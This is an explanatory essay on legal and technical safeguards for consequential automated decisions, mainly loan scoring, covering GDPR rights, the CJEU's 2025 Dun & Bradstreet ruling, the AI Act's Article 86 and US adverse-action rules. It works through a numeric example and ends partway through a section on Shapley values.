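# Explaining, documenting and reviewing AI decisions that seriously affect people

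## How AI decisions about people are made, and three safeguards

Banks, employers, insurers, online platforms and public bodies use AI systems to decide, or help staff decide, who gets credit, work, care or benefits. Such a decision is consequential when it has legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The affected person often learns only the result. Three safeguards can help that person: an explanation they can use, disclosure of what the system cannot do and where organisations may use it, and review by a human. These safeguards work at different points in the decision process, so this section describes that process first.

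### From data to decision

In an invented example, a woman applies for a loan on the website of a bank that uses a scoring model built and supplied by a software company. The data, the features, a score and a threshold come between her application and the bank's answer.

The data come from several sources. The Article 29 Working Party, the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities until 2018, distinguished three kinds in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017): data that people provide themselves, data that others observe about them, and data that is derived or inferred, such as an existing credit score. The applicant types in her income and address, but her record of missed payments comes from a credit bureau, and she may never have seen it.

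Features are the numbers that a model takes as inputs, and someone has to make them from the data. For example, the applicant's "debt share" is her monthly debt payments divided by her monthly income. Making features involves choices, such as whether rent counts as debt and whether a payment that arrived three days late counts as missed. A feature can also carry more information than its name suggests. The US Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices, according to the trade outlet PYMNTS in *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

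The model then turns the features into a score. In this example, the model is a logistic regression, a standard scoring model. It multiplies each feature by a weight, which the software company fitted to the records of past borrowers, and adds up the results. The sum, z, is the log-odds of repayment, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the borrower repays to the probability that she does not.

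z = 0.7 + 0.6 × monthly income in thousands of euros − 4 × debt share of income − 0.8 × missed payments + 0.1 × years at address

The applicant earns 2,500 euros a month, owes 45% of it in debt payments, has missed one payment and has lived at her address for two years.

| Input | Her value | Weight | Value × weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | | | 0.7 |
| Monthly income (thousands of euros) | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
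| Debt share of income | 0.45 | −4 | −1.8 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Years at address | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **Sum (z)** | | | **−0.2** |

The formula 1/(1+e^−z) converts the log-odds z into a probability, which is 0.45 for z = −0.2. The bank approves an application if the probability is above 0.5, so it refuses hers. These numbers are illustrative, and a real lender's model may have far more inputs and no formula that fits on one line.

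The 0.45 describes a group. If the model is right, about 45 of every 100 people with these four inputs would repay, and the applicant could be one of the 45. The Article 29 Working Party gave the example of a surgery's computer that places a patient in the group most likely to get heart disease. That profile is not necessarily inaccurate even if the patient never gets the disease. An applicant can fairly easily show that the bank has the wrong income on file, but because the score describes a group, it is much harder to show that 0.45 is the wrong probability for one person.

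The outcome also depends on the threshold the bank sets. If the bank had chosen 0.4, the applicant would have got her loan with the same score. A lender's threshold depends on how much it loses on a default and earns on a good loan, rather than on the individual applicant.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution for similar reasons, and the law depends on the same separation. The Working Party described two online loan applications. In one, a person decides whether to lend after looking at a computer-produced profile. In the other, an algorithm decides, and the applicant receives the answer without any meaningful human assessment beforehand. Only the second is a solely automated decision, meaning one without meaningful human involvement. A decision is still solely automated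 if a clerk routinely applies the computer's result without any actual influence on it.

In practice, the boundary between human and automated decisions can be hard to find. AI tools now score business borrowers and draft loan memos before bankers see a request, as PYMNTS reported in *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026). The bankers still decide, but they work from a file that software has already summarised. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a bureau's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making*.

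### Who acts at each stage

The usual names for the organisations involved come from the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems. *Article 3*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a provider as an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. In the loan example, the provider is the software company, which defines the features and fits the weights. The deployer is the bank, which collects the applicant's data, sets the threshold and answers her.

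Because the work is divided, the provider knows how the model performed in testing but never meets the applicant, while the bank has her file but may know little about how the weights were fitted. Two further terms in the Act concern what the provider tells the bank. The intended purpose is the use, context and conditions for which the provider says the system is meant, and the instructions for use are the provider's document explaining that purpose and the system's proper use to deployers.

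One organisation can be both provider and deployer, as when a bank builds a model for its own use. If the bank commissions the model from a contractor, it is less clear whether the bank is a provider. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that the words "have an AI system developed" leave open how much control over the work makes the client a provider. Staff can also change their employer's role without noticing. The law firm CMS, in its *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), gives the example of a recruiting team that uses Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build an agent that scores, ranks and shortlists candidates. The company may then be the provider of a high-risk system and have heavier duties as a result.

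The other two parties, the reviewer and the affected person, are people. The reviewer checks the system's output, either before it takes effect or after the affected person objects. If the reviewer departs from the output, this is called an override. The affected person supplies some of the data and bears the result. European data protection law calls this person the "data subject" and calls the bank the "controller", because it determines how and why to process the data.

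### Which decisions are consequential

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, limits solely automated decisions that have legal effects on people or affect them "similarly significantly". It doesn't define "legal effects" or "similarly significantly", so the Article 29 Working Party tried to clarify both. A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or legal status, as when an authority denies a housing benefit or refuses a person entry to a country. For other decisions, the Working Party considered how much they could alter a person's circumstances or choices, how long the impact would last, and whether they could exclude people or discriminate against them. It named decisions about credit, health services, jobs and university admissions as likely to qualify. The applicant's refusal clearly qualifies, because the GDPR's preamble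 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

In *Minding the machine*, a study of an earlier EU rule, Bygrave (2000) argued that a decision can be significant even if it changes nothing, as when a psychometric test results in no job offer for any of the applicants. Bygrave did not count trivial adverse effects as significant. The Working Party also considered the effects of most targeted advertising trivial, but it saw a possible exception where a company regularly aims adverts for high-interest loans at someone in financial difficulty. On this view, the same act can be harmless to most people and serious for a few, so an organisation cannot classify its decisions without knowing something about the people they affect.

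Other laws list uses instead of asking about effects. The AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, with an exception for detecting financial fraud, as the trade association Leaseurope notes in *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The duties for listed systems apply from 2 December 2027, after a postponement described in the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A list is easier to apply than a test of seriousness, but it can miss serious effects. For example, a customer whose bank freezes their account on a false suspicion of fraud may be worse off than one who fails to get a loan.

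In the United States, Colorado's amended AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that it will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers. The state's Department of Law has adopted rules that count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The rules therefore cover how a lender treats a borrower after approving the loan.

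### What each safeguard can do

An explanation gives the affected person the reasons for the decision. Suppose the missed payment on the applicant's file belongs to someone with a similar name. Neither the bank nor the provider has any reason to doubt the record. The applicant would spot the mistake at once, but only if the bank told her that a missed payment had counted against her. Of the three safeguards, only an explanation gives the reasons to the person who knows most about her own life, though it does not oblige the bank to change its decision.

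Disclosure deals with faults that no single case can reveal. Suppose the provider fitted the model to data on people with steady salaries, and it predicts poorly for the self-employed. A self-employed applicant who asked for reasons would hear accurate statements about her debts and her missed payment, but nothing about this fault. Someone can find it only by comparing predictions with outcomes for many borrowers. The provider can do this before it supplies the model, report the weakness in the instructions for use and exclude the self-employed from the intended purpose. The bank can then avoid using the model for those applicants before it has wrongly refused any of them.

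Of these safeguards, only human review can directly change the result of a case. A reviewer can also consider facts that the model has no input for. If the applicant missed her payment because she was in hospital, the formula still subtracts 0.8, but a reviewer can ask what happened and give the lapse less weight. Reviewers also make mistakes, and one who sees a single file at a time will have difficulty noticing that the model fails for the self-employed as a group.

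The safeguards also depend on each other. Bygrave argued that if people have a right to know the logic of an automated decision, the organisation must be able to understand that logic. It therefore needs documentation showing at least which categories of data the system uses and what role they play. A bank without such documents from its provider cannot explain much to the applicant, and its reviewer has little to check the score against.

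### Explaining the model and explaining one decision

"Explanation" has two senses, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind. An explanation of the model describes how it treats everyone. For example, a higher debt share lowers the score, and each missed payment reduces the log-odds by 0.8. The bank could publish this before anyone applies. An explanation of one decision describes how the model arrived at −0.2 for this applicant. It has to include what the bank believes about her, such as that there is a missed payment on her file, which she could not learn from the general explanation.

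With a model this simple, the applicant could calculate her own result from the general description if she had her data. Raising the debt share by 0.1 always lowers z by 0.4, but how much that lowers the probability depends on the rest of the file. Her probability would fall from 0.45 to 0.35. For someone with z = 3, it would fall from 0.95 to 0.93, and the bank would still approve the loan. In models where the inputs interact, the weight of one input can also depend on the others, so a general description becomes a poor guide to any one decision.

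Explanations in the two senses also serve different readers. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) reads the GDPR's rule on automated decisions as allowing an explanation only to the individual concerned. French law goes further for decisions by public authorities and lets third parties learn how a public algorithm works in general. A journalist or an association can use that general explanation to question a whole policy, while a loan applicant needs an explanation of the decision in her own case.

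### Origins in data protection law

The legal history begins in France. Early in 1974, the press and the public reacted strongly to plans for SAFARI, a system that would have used a single identifier for each person across all public registers. The *Rapport Tricot* (1975), a study in the archive of the French data protection authority CNIL, describes the episode. The legislation that followed covered more than databases. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, found that French legislators had looked at "crime coefficients" in the United States and feared a general flight from responsibility in the face of the computer, though they saw this mostly as a future problem.

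Parliament adopted the final text in December 1977, and it became the law of 6 January 1978. Article 2, as printed in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), covers decisions that involve assessing human conduct. It barred courts from basing such decisions even in part on an automated profile of a person, and barred public authorities and private organisations from basing them solely on one. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the data and reasoning behind automated results used against them. The law also created a commission with a public list of data processing systems, which recorded each system's purpose and the categories of data it held. The 1978 law therefore contained early forms of all three safeguards, although the list did not record how often each system went wrong.

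Very few countries followed until the EU adopted its Data Protection Directive in 1995. The European Commission's first draft, in 1990, had no exceptions to its restriction on automated decisions. The Commission said it worried that institutions would judge people by their "data shadow" and leave them no influence over the outcome. By 1992 it accepted that a bank might approve a loan on a score alone, but said that after a negative score the bank should protect the applicant's interests, for example by delaying its final answer until it had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case (quoted in Bygrave). Article 15 of the finished directive gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of matters such as creditworthiness or performance at work, with exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law.

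Bygrave compared that right to a house of cards because it failed if any one of its conditions was missing. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) describes the provision as little noticed and scarcely litigated until the GDPR revived it. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016 and has applied it since May 2018. Article 22 of the GDPR carried the rule over and added the person's explicit consent as an exception. It also gave people affected under the contract and consent exceptions a right to human intervention and a right to contest the decision. Article 22 remains in force in the EU, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* records. The United Kingdom kept the rule after leaving the EU but replaced it in February 2026 with provisions that Rijo describes as more permissive, under which most significant automated decisions are lawful if the organisation provides safeguards.

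## What the law requires an explanation to contain

If the loan applicant wants to know why the bank refused her, she can use Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the decision, and about its significance and envisaged consequences for her. Article 22 gives her ways to contest a solely automated decision but doesn't mention an explanation. That word appears only in the law's preamble, which isn't binding.

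Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the law entitles people to an explanation of their own case or only to general information about the system. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026), Austria's Federal Administrative Court and appeal judges in Amsterdam took the view that a company had to disclose how much weight each factor carried across all cases, but not how the factors affected one person's result. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) settled the matter in February 2025, in a dispute over a phone contract costing ten euros a month.

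### The phone contract

In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a contract with a woman, identified as CK, because a credit bureau's automated assessment had rated her as not creditworthy enough. She went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the bureau, now named Dun & Bradstreet Austria, to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The bureau challenged the order in court, arguing that it did not have to tell her more because the rest was a trade secret.

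The bureau sent CK only a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that she could not understand from this how the bureau had arrived at its prediction about her. The score also contradicted the refusal, because it showed very good credit standing while the profile behind the refusal classed her as unable to pay ten euros a month.

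The 2019 ruling became final, but the bureau sent nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to do so because it considered the bureau's answer sufficient. CK sued the city, and Vienna's Administrative Court then had to decide exactly what the bureau must hand over. It appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

- the personal data that the bureau turned into factors, such as date of birth, address and sex
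- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the bureau to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer. The loan applicant would similarly receive her four inputs, the formula, the four products in the table and a list of other applicants' results. She could then recalculate the −0.2 herself and look for signs that the bank had used a different rule for other people. In 2022 the Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the law required this much.

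### The standard the Court set

The CJEU began with the word "meaningful", whose sense varies between the official language versions. The Dutch and Portuguese versions suggest useful information, the Romanian relevant information, and the Spanish and Polish important information. In English and German, the word can refer to both how easy the information is to understand and how valuable it is. The judges treated these meanings as complementary. They gave more attention to the purpose of the right, noting that people who don't understand the reasons for a decision cannot properly express their view or contest it.

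The EU Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR contains "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision-making mechanism works and of the result it produced for the person concerned. The controller must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, even if the system is complex.

A controller cannot meet this standard by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because most people could not use either. The person has to be able to understand which of their data the controller used. The judges added that, for profiling of this kind, the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, but they did not make this a general rule.

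The Court did not adopt the expert's list. CK was not automatically entitled to the comparison scores, although a separate part of Article 15 let her get her own data and check them for errors. On the contradictory scores, the judges required the bureau to explain how it reached the result of the "actual" profiling, and any difference between that result and the one it had sent her, so a clear account of some other calculation would not comply.

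The Court rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied people access whenever it would compromise a business secret. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret, such as a bank that considers its scoring method confidential, must now show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see.

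### Similar duties in other laws

The GDPR right depends on the decision being solely automated. If a bank employee studied the applicant's file and made a real decision, the bank could argue that Article 15(1)(h) does not apply. The SCHUFA judgment limits that argument where the lender relied strongly on a credit bureau's score.

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive avoids most of this difficulty. Its Article 18(8), which has applied since 20 November 2026, covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. The lender must explain the assessment clearly and comprehensibly, including the logic and risks of the processing and its significance and effects on the decision. Górski welcomes the lower threshold but finds the required content "anything but clear". "Logic" could mean anything from a remark that the bank used AI to a full set of equations.

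Article 86 of the AI Act covers more than credit decisions. Under the text in Holistic AI's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies when the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual by the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center for Austria's social ministry, interprets the right as covering decisions made by people, provided the system's output was more than a subordinate consideration.

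Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. According to Górski, it therefore does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive covers the subject. The consumer federation BEUC takes a similar view of cases under the GDPR in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). The Austrian manual nevertheless uses credit scoring as one of its examples for Article 86. The phrase "only to the extent" gives this reading some support, since Article 86 might still add an element that the other law lacks.

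Article 86 is probably most useful outside credit. For example, a recruiter might reject a job applicant after reading an AI system's ranking of the candidates. Because the recruiter made the decision, the GDPR right may not apply, and the credit directive does not cover hiring. Article 86 may therefore give the applicant the only one of these rights available.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to ask for them. This applies whether a person or a model made the decision. The lender cannot say only that the applicant's score was too low. The rule's official commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and it requires the lender to give the actual reasons even if their connection with creditworthiness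 is unclear to the applicant. But the lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, published two circulars about applying these rules to AI. The 2022 circular said that lenders using complex algorithms still had to give specific reasons. The 2023 circular added that lenders could not just tick the closest reason on the bureau's sample form if it was not the real one. The bureau withdrew its circulars in May 2025, but the Act, Regulation B and the commentary remained, so lenders still owe accurate and specific reasons. However, lenders no longer have the bureau's detailed statement of how it understood that duty, and applicants can no longer point to it.

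Colorado's amended AI law, SB 26-189, requires disclosure when AI is used, while federal law requires reasons when an applicant is refused. A refused applicant in Colorado will therefore still need the reasons given under federal law to know what counted against her.

| Law | When the duty arises | Who must explain | What the affected person can get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The person asks about a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Controller | The logic involved, its significance and the envisaged consequences |
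| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data | Lender | The assessment, with the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A deployer bases a decision with serious effects on a listed high-risk system's output | Deployer | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
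| US Regulation B | A lender refuses credit, with or without AI | Lender | The specific principal reasons |

### Whether Article 86 already applies

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act has formally applied for four months, even though amendments in July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties. For the uses listed in Annex III, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III until December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendments skip from Article 77 to Article 95 without changing it. It therefore follows the Act's general starting date, which is still 2 August 2026, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* confirms.

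A deployer could still argue that Article 86 does not apply yet, because it concerns high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which makes a listed system high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. An affected person could answer that Annex III already identifies the systems and that the legislators chose which sections to delay. The legislators said they delayed them because technical standards were missing and national authorities were not ready, but an employer hardly needs a technical standard to tell applicants why it rejected them.

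Article 111(2), the rule on older systems, gives deployers a better argument that they owe no explanation. As amended, it applies "this Regulation" to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if the design later changes significantly. The Act counts deployers as operators, and the Bavarian business association vbw, in its *Handlungshilfe zum Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also reads the rule as covering both providers and deployers. "This Regulation" would also include Article 86, so on this reading an employer could buy a ranking system now and use it for years without owing anyone an Article 86 explanation, as long as the provider did not significantly change the design. Even a copy bought after December 2027 could qualify. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), explains that it is enough for one unit of the same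 type and model to have been on the market before the date.

The preamble to the amendments suggests a narrower purpose. It discusses giving providers more time and letting them sell existing designs without new certification, which has little to do with answering a rejected applicant. But the article itself contains no such limit, so a court would have to read one into it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

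The postponement weakens Article 86 even where it applies. The delayed part of the Act includes the deployer's duty to tell people that it is using a listed high-risk system on them and the provider's duty to supply instructions for use. Until December 2027, a rejected job applicant may have a right to an explanation but receive no notice under the Act that such a system was used, and the employer may lack the documents it needs to give a good explanation. The loan applicant is in a better position because her rights under the GDPR and the credit directive do not depend on this timetable.

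### The Dutch draft guidance

The CJEU left organisations to work out what an intelligible explanation looks like. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), proposed an answer in a draft in April 2026, which the marketing trade outlet PPC Land (2026) describes in detail. The rest of this account covers that draft, which the AP planned to revise and finalise after comments closed on 26 May.

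The AP distinguishes between a general explanation and a specific one. An organisation must always have the general explanation available, for instance in its privacy statement, and normally before it makes any decisions. It must give the specific explanation to a person who asks for it, in principle within one month. The specific explanation must include the personal data used as factors, the essential elements of the algorithm, and the relationship between the data and the outcome. The AP counts the weighting of factors and the intermediate steps among the essential elements, which is more than the CJEU expressly required.

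How hard a decision is to explain depends on the model. The AP considers small regression models and small decision trees easy to explain, and the loan model, with its four inputs, belongs in that group. Larger models need extra techniques, such as feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its inputs. The AP doubts that these techniques are enough on their own, citing a study that found none of them yet explains a decision completely enough for the person affected to check it. Organisations may therefore have to add information about the context.

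The AP sees no adequate technique for explaining the most opaque models. An organisation must therefore establish before it deploys a model whether it will be able to explain the decisions. If it cannot, it should apparently not use that model for solely automated decisions. The AP also rejects asking a language model to explain itself. A later section examines this practice.

The AP's example of a bad explanation tells a loan applicant "You scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1" and that this led to the rejection. Its better version says that the amount of the requested loan had the greatest effect. The AP also cites an Amsterdam court that found "may", "could" and "possibly" too unclear for an explanation. An organisation that limits an explanation because of trade secrets or a risk of manipulation must say that it has done so and why, and must tell the person how to complain. A general worry about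 its economic interests is not a sufficient reason for limiting an explanation.

### A letter to the loan applicant

With a model this small, the bank can meet these requirements on one page. It could write:

> Dear applicant,
>
> We refused your loan application. A scoring system made this decision, and no member of staff assessed your case.
>
> The system used four facts about you: your monthly income of 2,500 euros, your monthly debt payments of 1,125 euros (45% of your income), your two years at your current address, and one missed payment. You gave us the first three. The missed payment comes from your record at [credit bureau], which lists it under [lender and date].
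>
> The system estimates how likely an applicant is to repay. A higher income and more years at one address raise the estimate. Spending a larger share of income on debts lowers it, as does each missed payment. We use these facts because they helped to predict which of our past borrowers repaid.
>
> Your estimate was 45%, which means we expect about 45 of every 100 applicants with these four facts to repay. We lend only if the estimate is above 50%, so the estimate alone led to the refusal.
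>
> Without the missed payment, your estimate would have been 65% and we would have approved the loan. We would also have approved it if your debt payments had been below 1,000 euros a month.
>
> The estimate describes a group and can be wrong about you. It doesn't take into account why you missed a payment. If the credit bureau's record is wrong, the estimate is wrong too.
>
> You have the right to have a member of staff review this decision, to give us your view and to contest the decision. You also have the right to a copy of your data and to have errors corrected. You can use these rights by writing to [contact]. You can also complain to [data protection authority].

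The fifth paragraph follows the CJEU's suggestion to explain how different data would have changed the result. Both statements in it come from the formula. Removing the missed payment raises z from −0.2 to 0.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.65. A debt share of 40% would bring z to exactly zero, so she needs a share slightly below that. The paragraph on the limits of the estimate covers the "risks" of the processing, which the credit directive requires. That rule is two weeks old, and nobody can be sure how much detail courts will expect.

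The most useful details are probably the lender and the date of the missed payment. She can recognise a stranger's debt from these, but would learn almost nothing from the phrase "credit history".

To satisfy the Dutch draft as well, the bank would probably have to add the weights, and a short annex with the table of inputs would be enough here. The letter does not name a "main reason" because any ranking depends on what the bank compares her with, which the next section discusses. An American lender would have to name the principal reasons because Regulation B requires them. Its notice could be much shorter, giving only "excessive obligations in relation to income" and "delinquent past or present credit obligations" as reasons. Those reasons would be accurate, but she would not learn that either change on its own would have got her the loan.

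### The objection that explanations pacify people

*A Procedural Sedative* (Metikoš, 2025) argues that the CJEU has made it easy for a bank to give an unhelpful explanation. Because the Court excluded technical material that lay people cannot understand, the bank, as controller, writes the explanation and chooses what to include, and it has an interest in not being held accountable. The person may feel better informed but still have no real means of challenging the decision.

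Metikoš adds that explanations of complex models can be unreliable, and that different methods can give contradictory accounts of the same model. In his view, the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. He also expects companies to use the trade-secret procedure to gain time, because the authorities that must weigh the interests are already overworked.

In the loan example, the bank could choose to write, truthfully, that it would have approved the applicant's loan if she had lived at her address for more than four years. This explanation describes how different data would have changed the result, so it resembles what the CJEU said a court could accept. It would also draw her attention away from the missed payment, the one fact in the file that she might be able to disprove.

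The judgment gives her some protection against this. She must be able to understand which of her data the bank used, so the missed payment has to appear somewhere, and she can get a copy of the record. Metikoš's remark about accuracy also goes too far as a reading of the law. The Court required an account of the procedure "actually applied", and it applied those words to the bureau's contradictory answer, so an inaccurate explanation breaks the rule. He is right, though, that she has no good way to find out whether the explanation is accurate. The expert's list of comparison scores would have helped her check, but the Court did not require it. An authority can demand all the information it needs from a company, but she then depends on whether it does so, and how quickly.

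CK's case supports his point about delay. The authority and the Austrian court both sided with her. But more than five years passed between the 2019 ruling and the CJEU's judgment, which sent the case back to Vienna, and few people would pursue a dispute over ten euros a month for that long.

Explanations sometimes expose a serious wrong. The AP's draft describes a Finnish man who asked why a lender had automatically rejected him and learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. His case started a wider debate about discrimination by algorithms. Although one case cannot show how often this happens, it shows that explaining how different data would have changed a decision can reveal something the lender would presumably prefer not to disclose.

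Another reply, supported by research on procedural justice, is that people value being informed and heard even when the outcome stays the same. Metikoš accepts the finding but warns that a process that feels fair can make people accept a bad decision. This seems to me a fair criticism of measuring success by satisfaction, but it doesn't count against explanations that people can act on.

BEUC wants EU guidelines on Article 86 to connect the explanation with the right to complain to a market surveillance authority, so that people learn enough to recognise a possible breach. It also wants deployers to explain serious decisions without waiting for a request, and to give their reasons within a short deadline if they refuse. Metikoš goes further and wants courts to read Article 86 as requiring models that people can understand directly, with as much access as possible for critical outsiders. That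 access would address the problem of checking explanations, which better-written letters cannot solve.

### Explanation or justification

Górski also thinks that the current approach can become a "regulatory fiction", but he proposes a different remedy. He argues that technical explanations help developers find faults and improve models, but that consumers cannot do much with weights or formulas. In his view, the law should require a justification that sets out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and the argument that leads from them to the decision.

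Górski draws on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. A judge must give reasons that the parties can test against the law, but isn't expected to describe the brain activity that produced the decision. A judge who relies on an expert must also do more than say that the expert decided, and Górski expects the same of a bank that relies on a score.

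A justification can be persuasive and still have nothing to do with how the decision was made. A bank could refuse the applicant because of the missed payment and then defend the refusal by citing her debts. Górski's comparison with judges adds to this concern, because he notes that personal bias or intuition can affect a ruling without appearing in the stated reasons. The CJEU's standard does not allow a controller to substitute other reasons, since it has to explain what it actually applied. Górski's conclusion is compatible with that standard, as he reads the right broadly to cover both a technical explanation and a legal justification.

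His evidence is also narrower than his conclusion. In the studies he cites, lawyers were unsure what to make of the output of explanation tools, such as passages of text in which the software had marked the words that mattered most. That is a good reason not to send raw output to consumers, but it is little evidence about a plain-language letter like the one above, which explains how the model reached its result without any technical output.

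The bank's letter does not justify the use of years at an address under the credit directive. The directive requires lenders to assess creditworthiness on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and the information must be necessary and proportionate. In the letter, the bank says that it uses years at an address because they help to predict repayment. That explains why the factor is in the model, but the applicant could reply that moving house is not a financial circumstance. To answer her, the bank would have to justify its choice of factor under the directive, which it cannot do with a calculation from the formula.

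## How reasons are computed from a scoring model

The bank's letter to the loan applicant did not name a main reason for the refusal. American lenders must name the principal reasons, so they need a way to rank them. If the model is simple, a lender can read the reasons directly from it. If it is complex, the lender can divide the score among the inputs with Shapley values, or approximate the model near one applicant with a method called LIME. All of these methods involve choices that can change the list of reasons even when the model and the applicant's file stay the same.

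### Scorecards and the reference applicant

A scorecard gives points for each input and adds them up. The loan model works this way, since z is a constant plus four products. To find her reasons, the bank needs to know how many points she lost on each input compared with somebody else. Ranking the products themselves would put debts (−1.8) ahead of the missed payment (−0.8), but it could never give low income as a reason for a refusal, because the product for income (+1.5 for her) is positive for anyone who earns anything.

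It therefore chooses a reference applicant and calculates, for each input:

share of z = weight × (her value − reference value)

The table shows this for two references. One is the average of all applicants. The other is an approved applicant on a modest income who moved house a year ago.

| Input | Her value | Average applicant | Share of z | Recent mover | Share of z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
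| Monthly income (thousands of euros) | 2.5 | 3.0 | −0.30 | 2.6 | −0.06 |
| Debt share of income | 0.45 | 0.30 | −0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.25 | −0.60 | 0 | −0.80 |
| Years at address | 2 | 6 | −0.40 | 1 | +0.10 |
| **Total** | | | **−1.90** | | **−0.96** |

The average applicant has a z of 1.7 and the recent mover has a z of 0.76. Both columns add up correctly, because 1.7 − 1.90 and 0.76 − 0.96 both equal the applicant's z of −0.2.

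Her debts and the missed payment tie as the main reason when she is compared with the average applicant. The missed payment is four times as important as the debts when she is compared with the recent mover. The effect of her time at the address even changes sign between the two comparisons, so the bank could truthfully write that it counted against her or that it counted in her favour.

Percentages also mean little unless the reference is stated. Górski gives the example of an applicant's age contributing 40% towards a rejection. In the loan case, the missed payment contributed 32% of the gap when the reference was the average applicant and 83% when it was the recent mover.

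To explain a refusal, it is probably better to compare the refused applicant with someone who only just passed than with the average applicant. The model gives the average applicant an 85% chance of repaying, far above the 50% the bank requires, so that comparison shows why she is below average rather than why she missed the cut-off. But many different files produce a probability just above 50%, some with heavy debts and a clean record and others with small debts and a missed payment, and each would give her a different list of reasons. The bank can at least choose one reference before it sees any applications, use it for everybody and say in the letter what it is, so that it can't pick the comparison that makes a particular refusal look best.

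The US Fair Credit Reporting Act covers credit bureaus and the scores based on their records. It defines a score's "key factors" as the reasons that lowered it, in order of "their effect on the credit score", according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024). The definition doesn't say what to measure the effect against.

Key factors also explain only the score. The same notice quotes the official commentary on Regulation B, in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) warns that disclosing key factors does not satisfy the separate duty to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Suppose the bank bought a credit bureau's score and used it alongside her income and debts. The key factors would explain why the bureau's score was low, even if the bank had refused her because of her debts.

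### Shapley values

With a scorecard, the bank can work out the effect of each input separately. In a model where inputs interact, a missed payment might matter a lot for someone with heavy debts and hardly at all for someone with none. The bank then has to decide how to divide the joint effect between the two inputs.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for this in 1953, as a way of dividing the proceeds of cooperation among the participants. Applied to the loan model, the procedure starts with the reference applicant's file and replaces the values with hers, one input at a time, while recording how much the output changes at each step. The result can depend on the order, so the procedure goes through every possible order and averages the changes for each input. With four inputs there are 24 orders. The formula is:

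share of input i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

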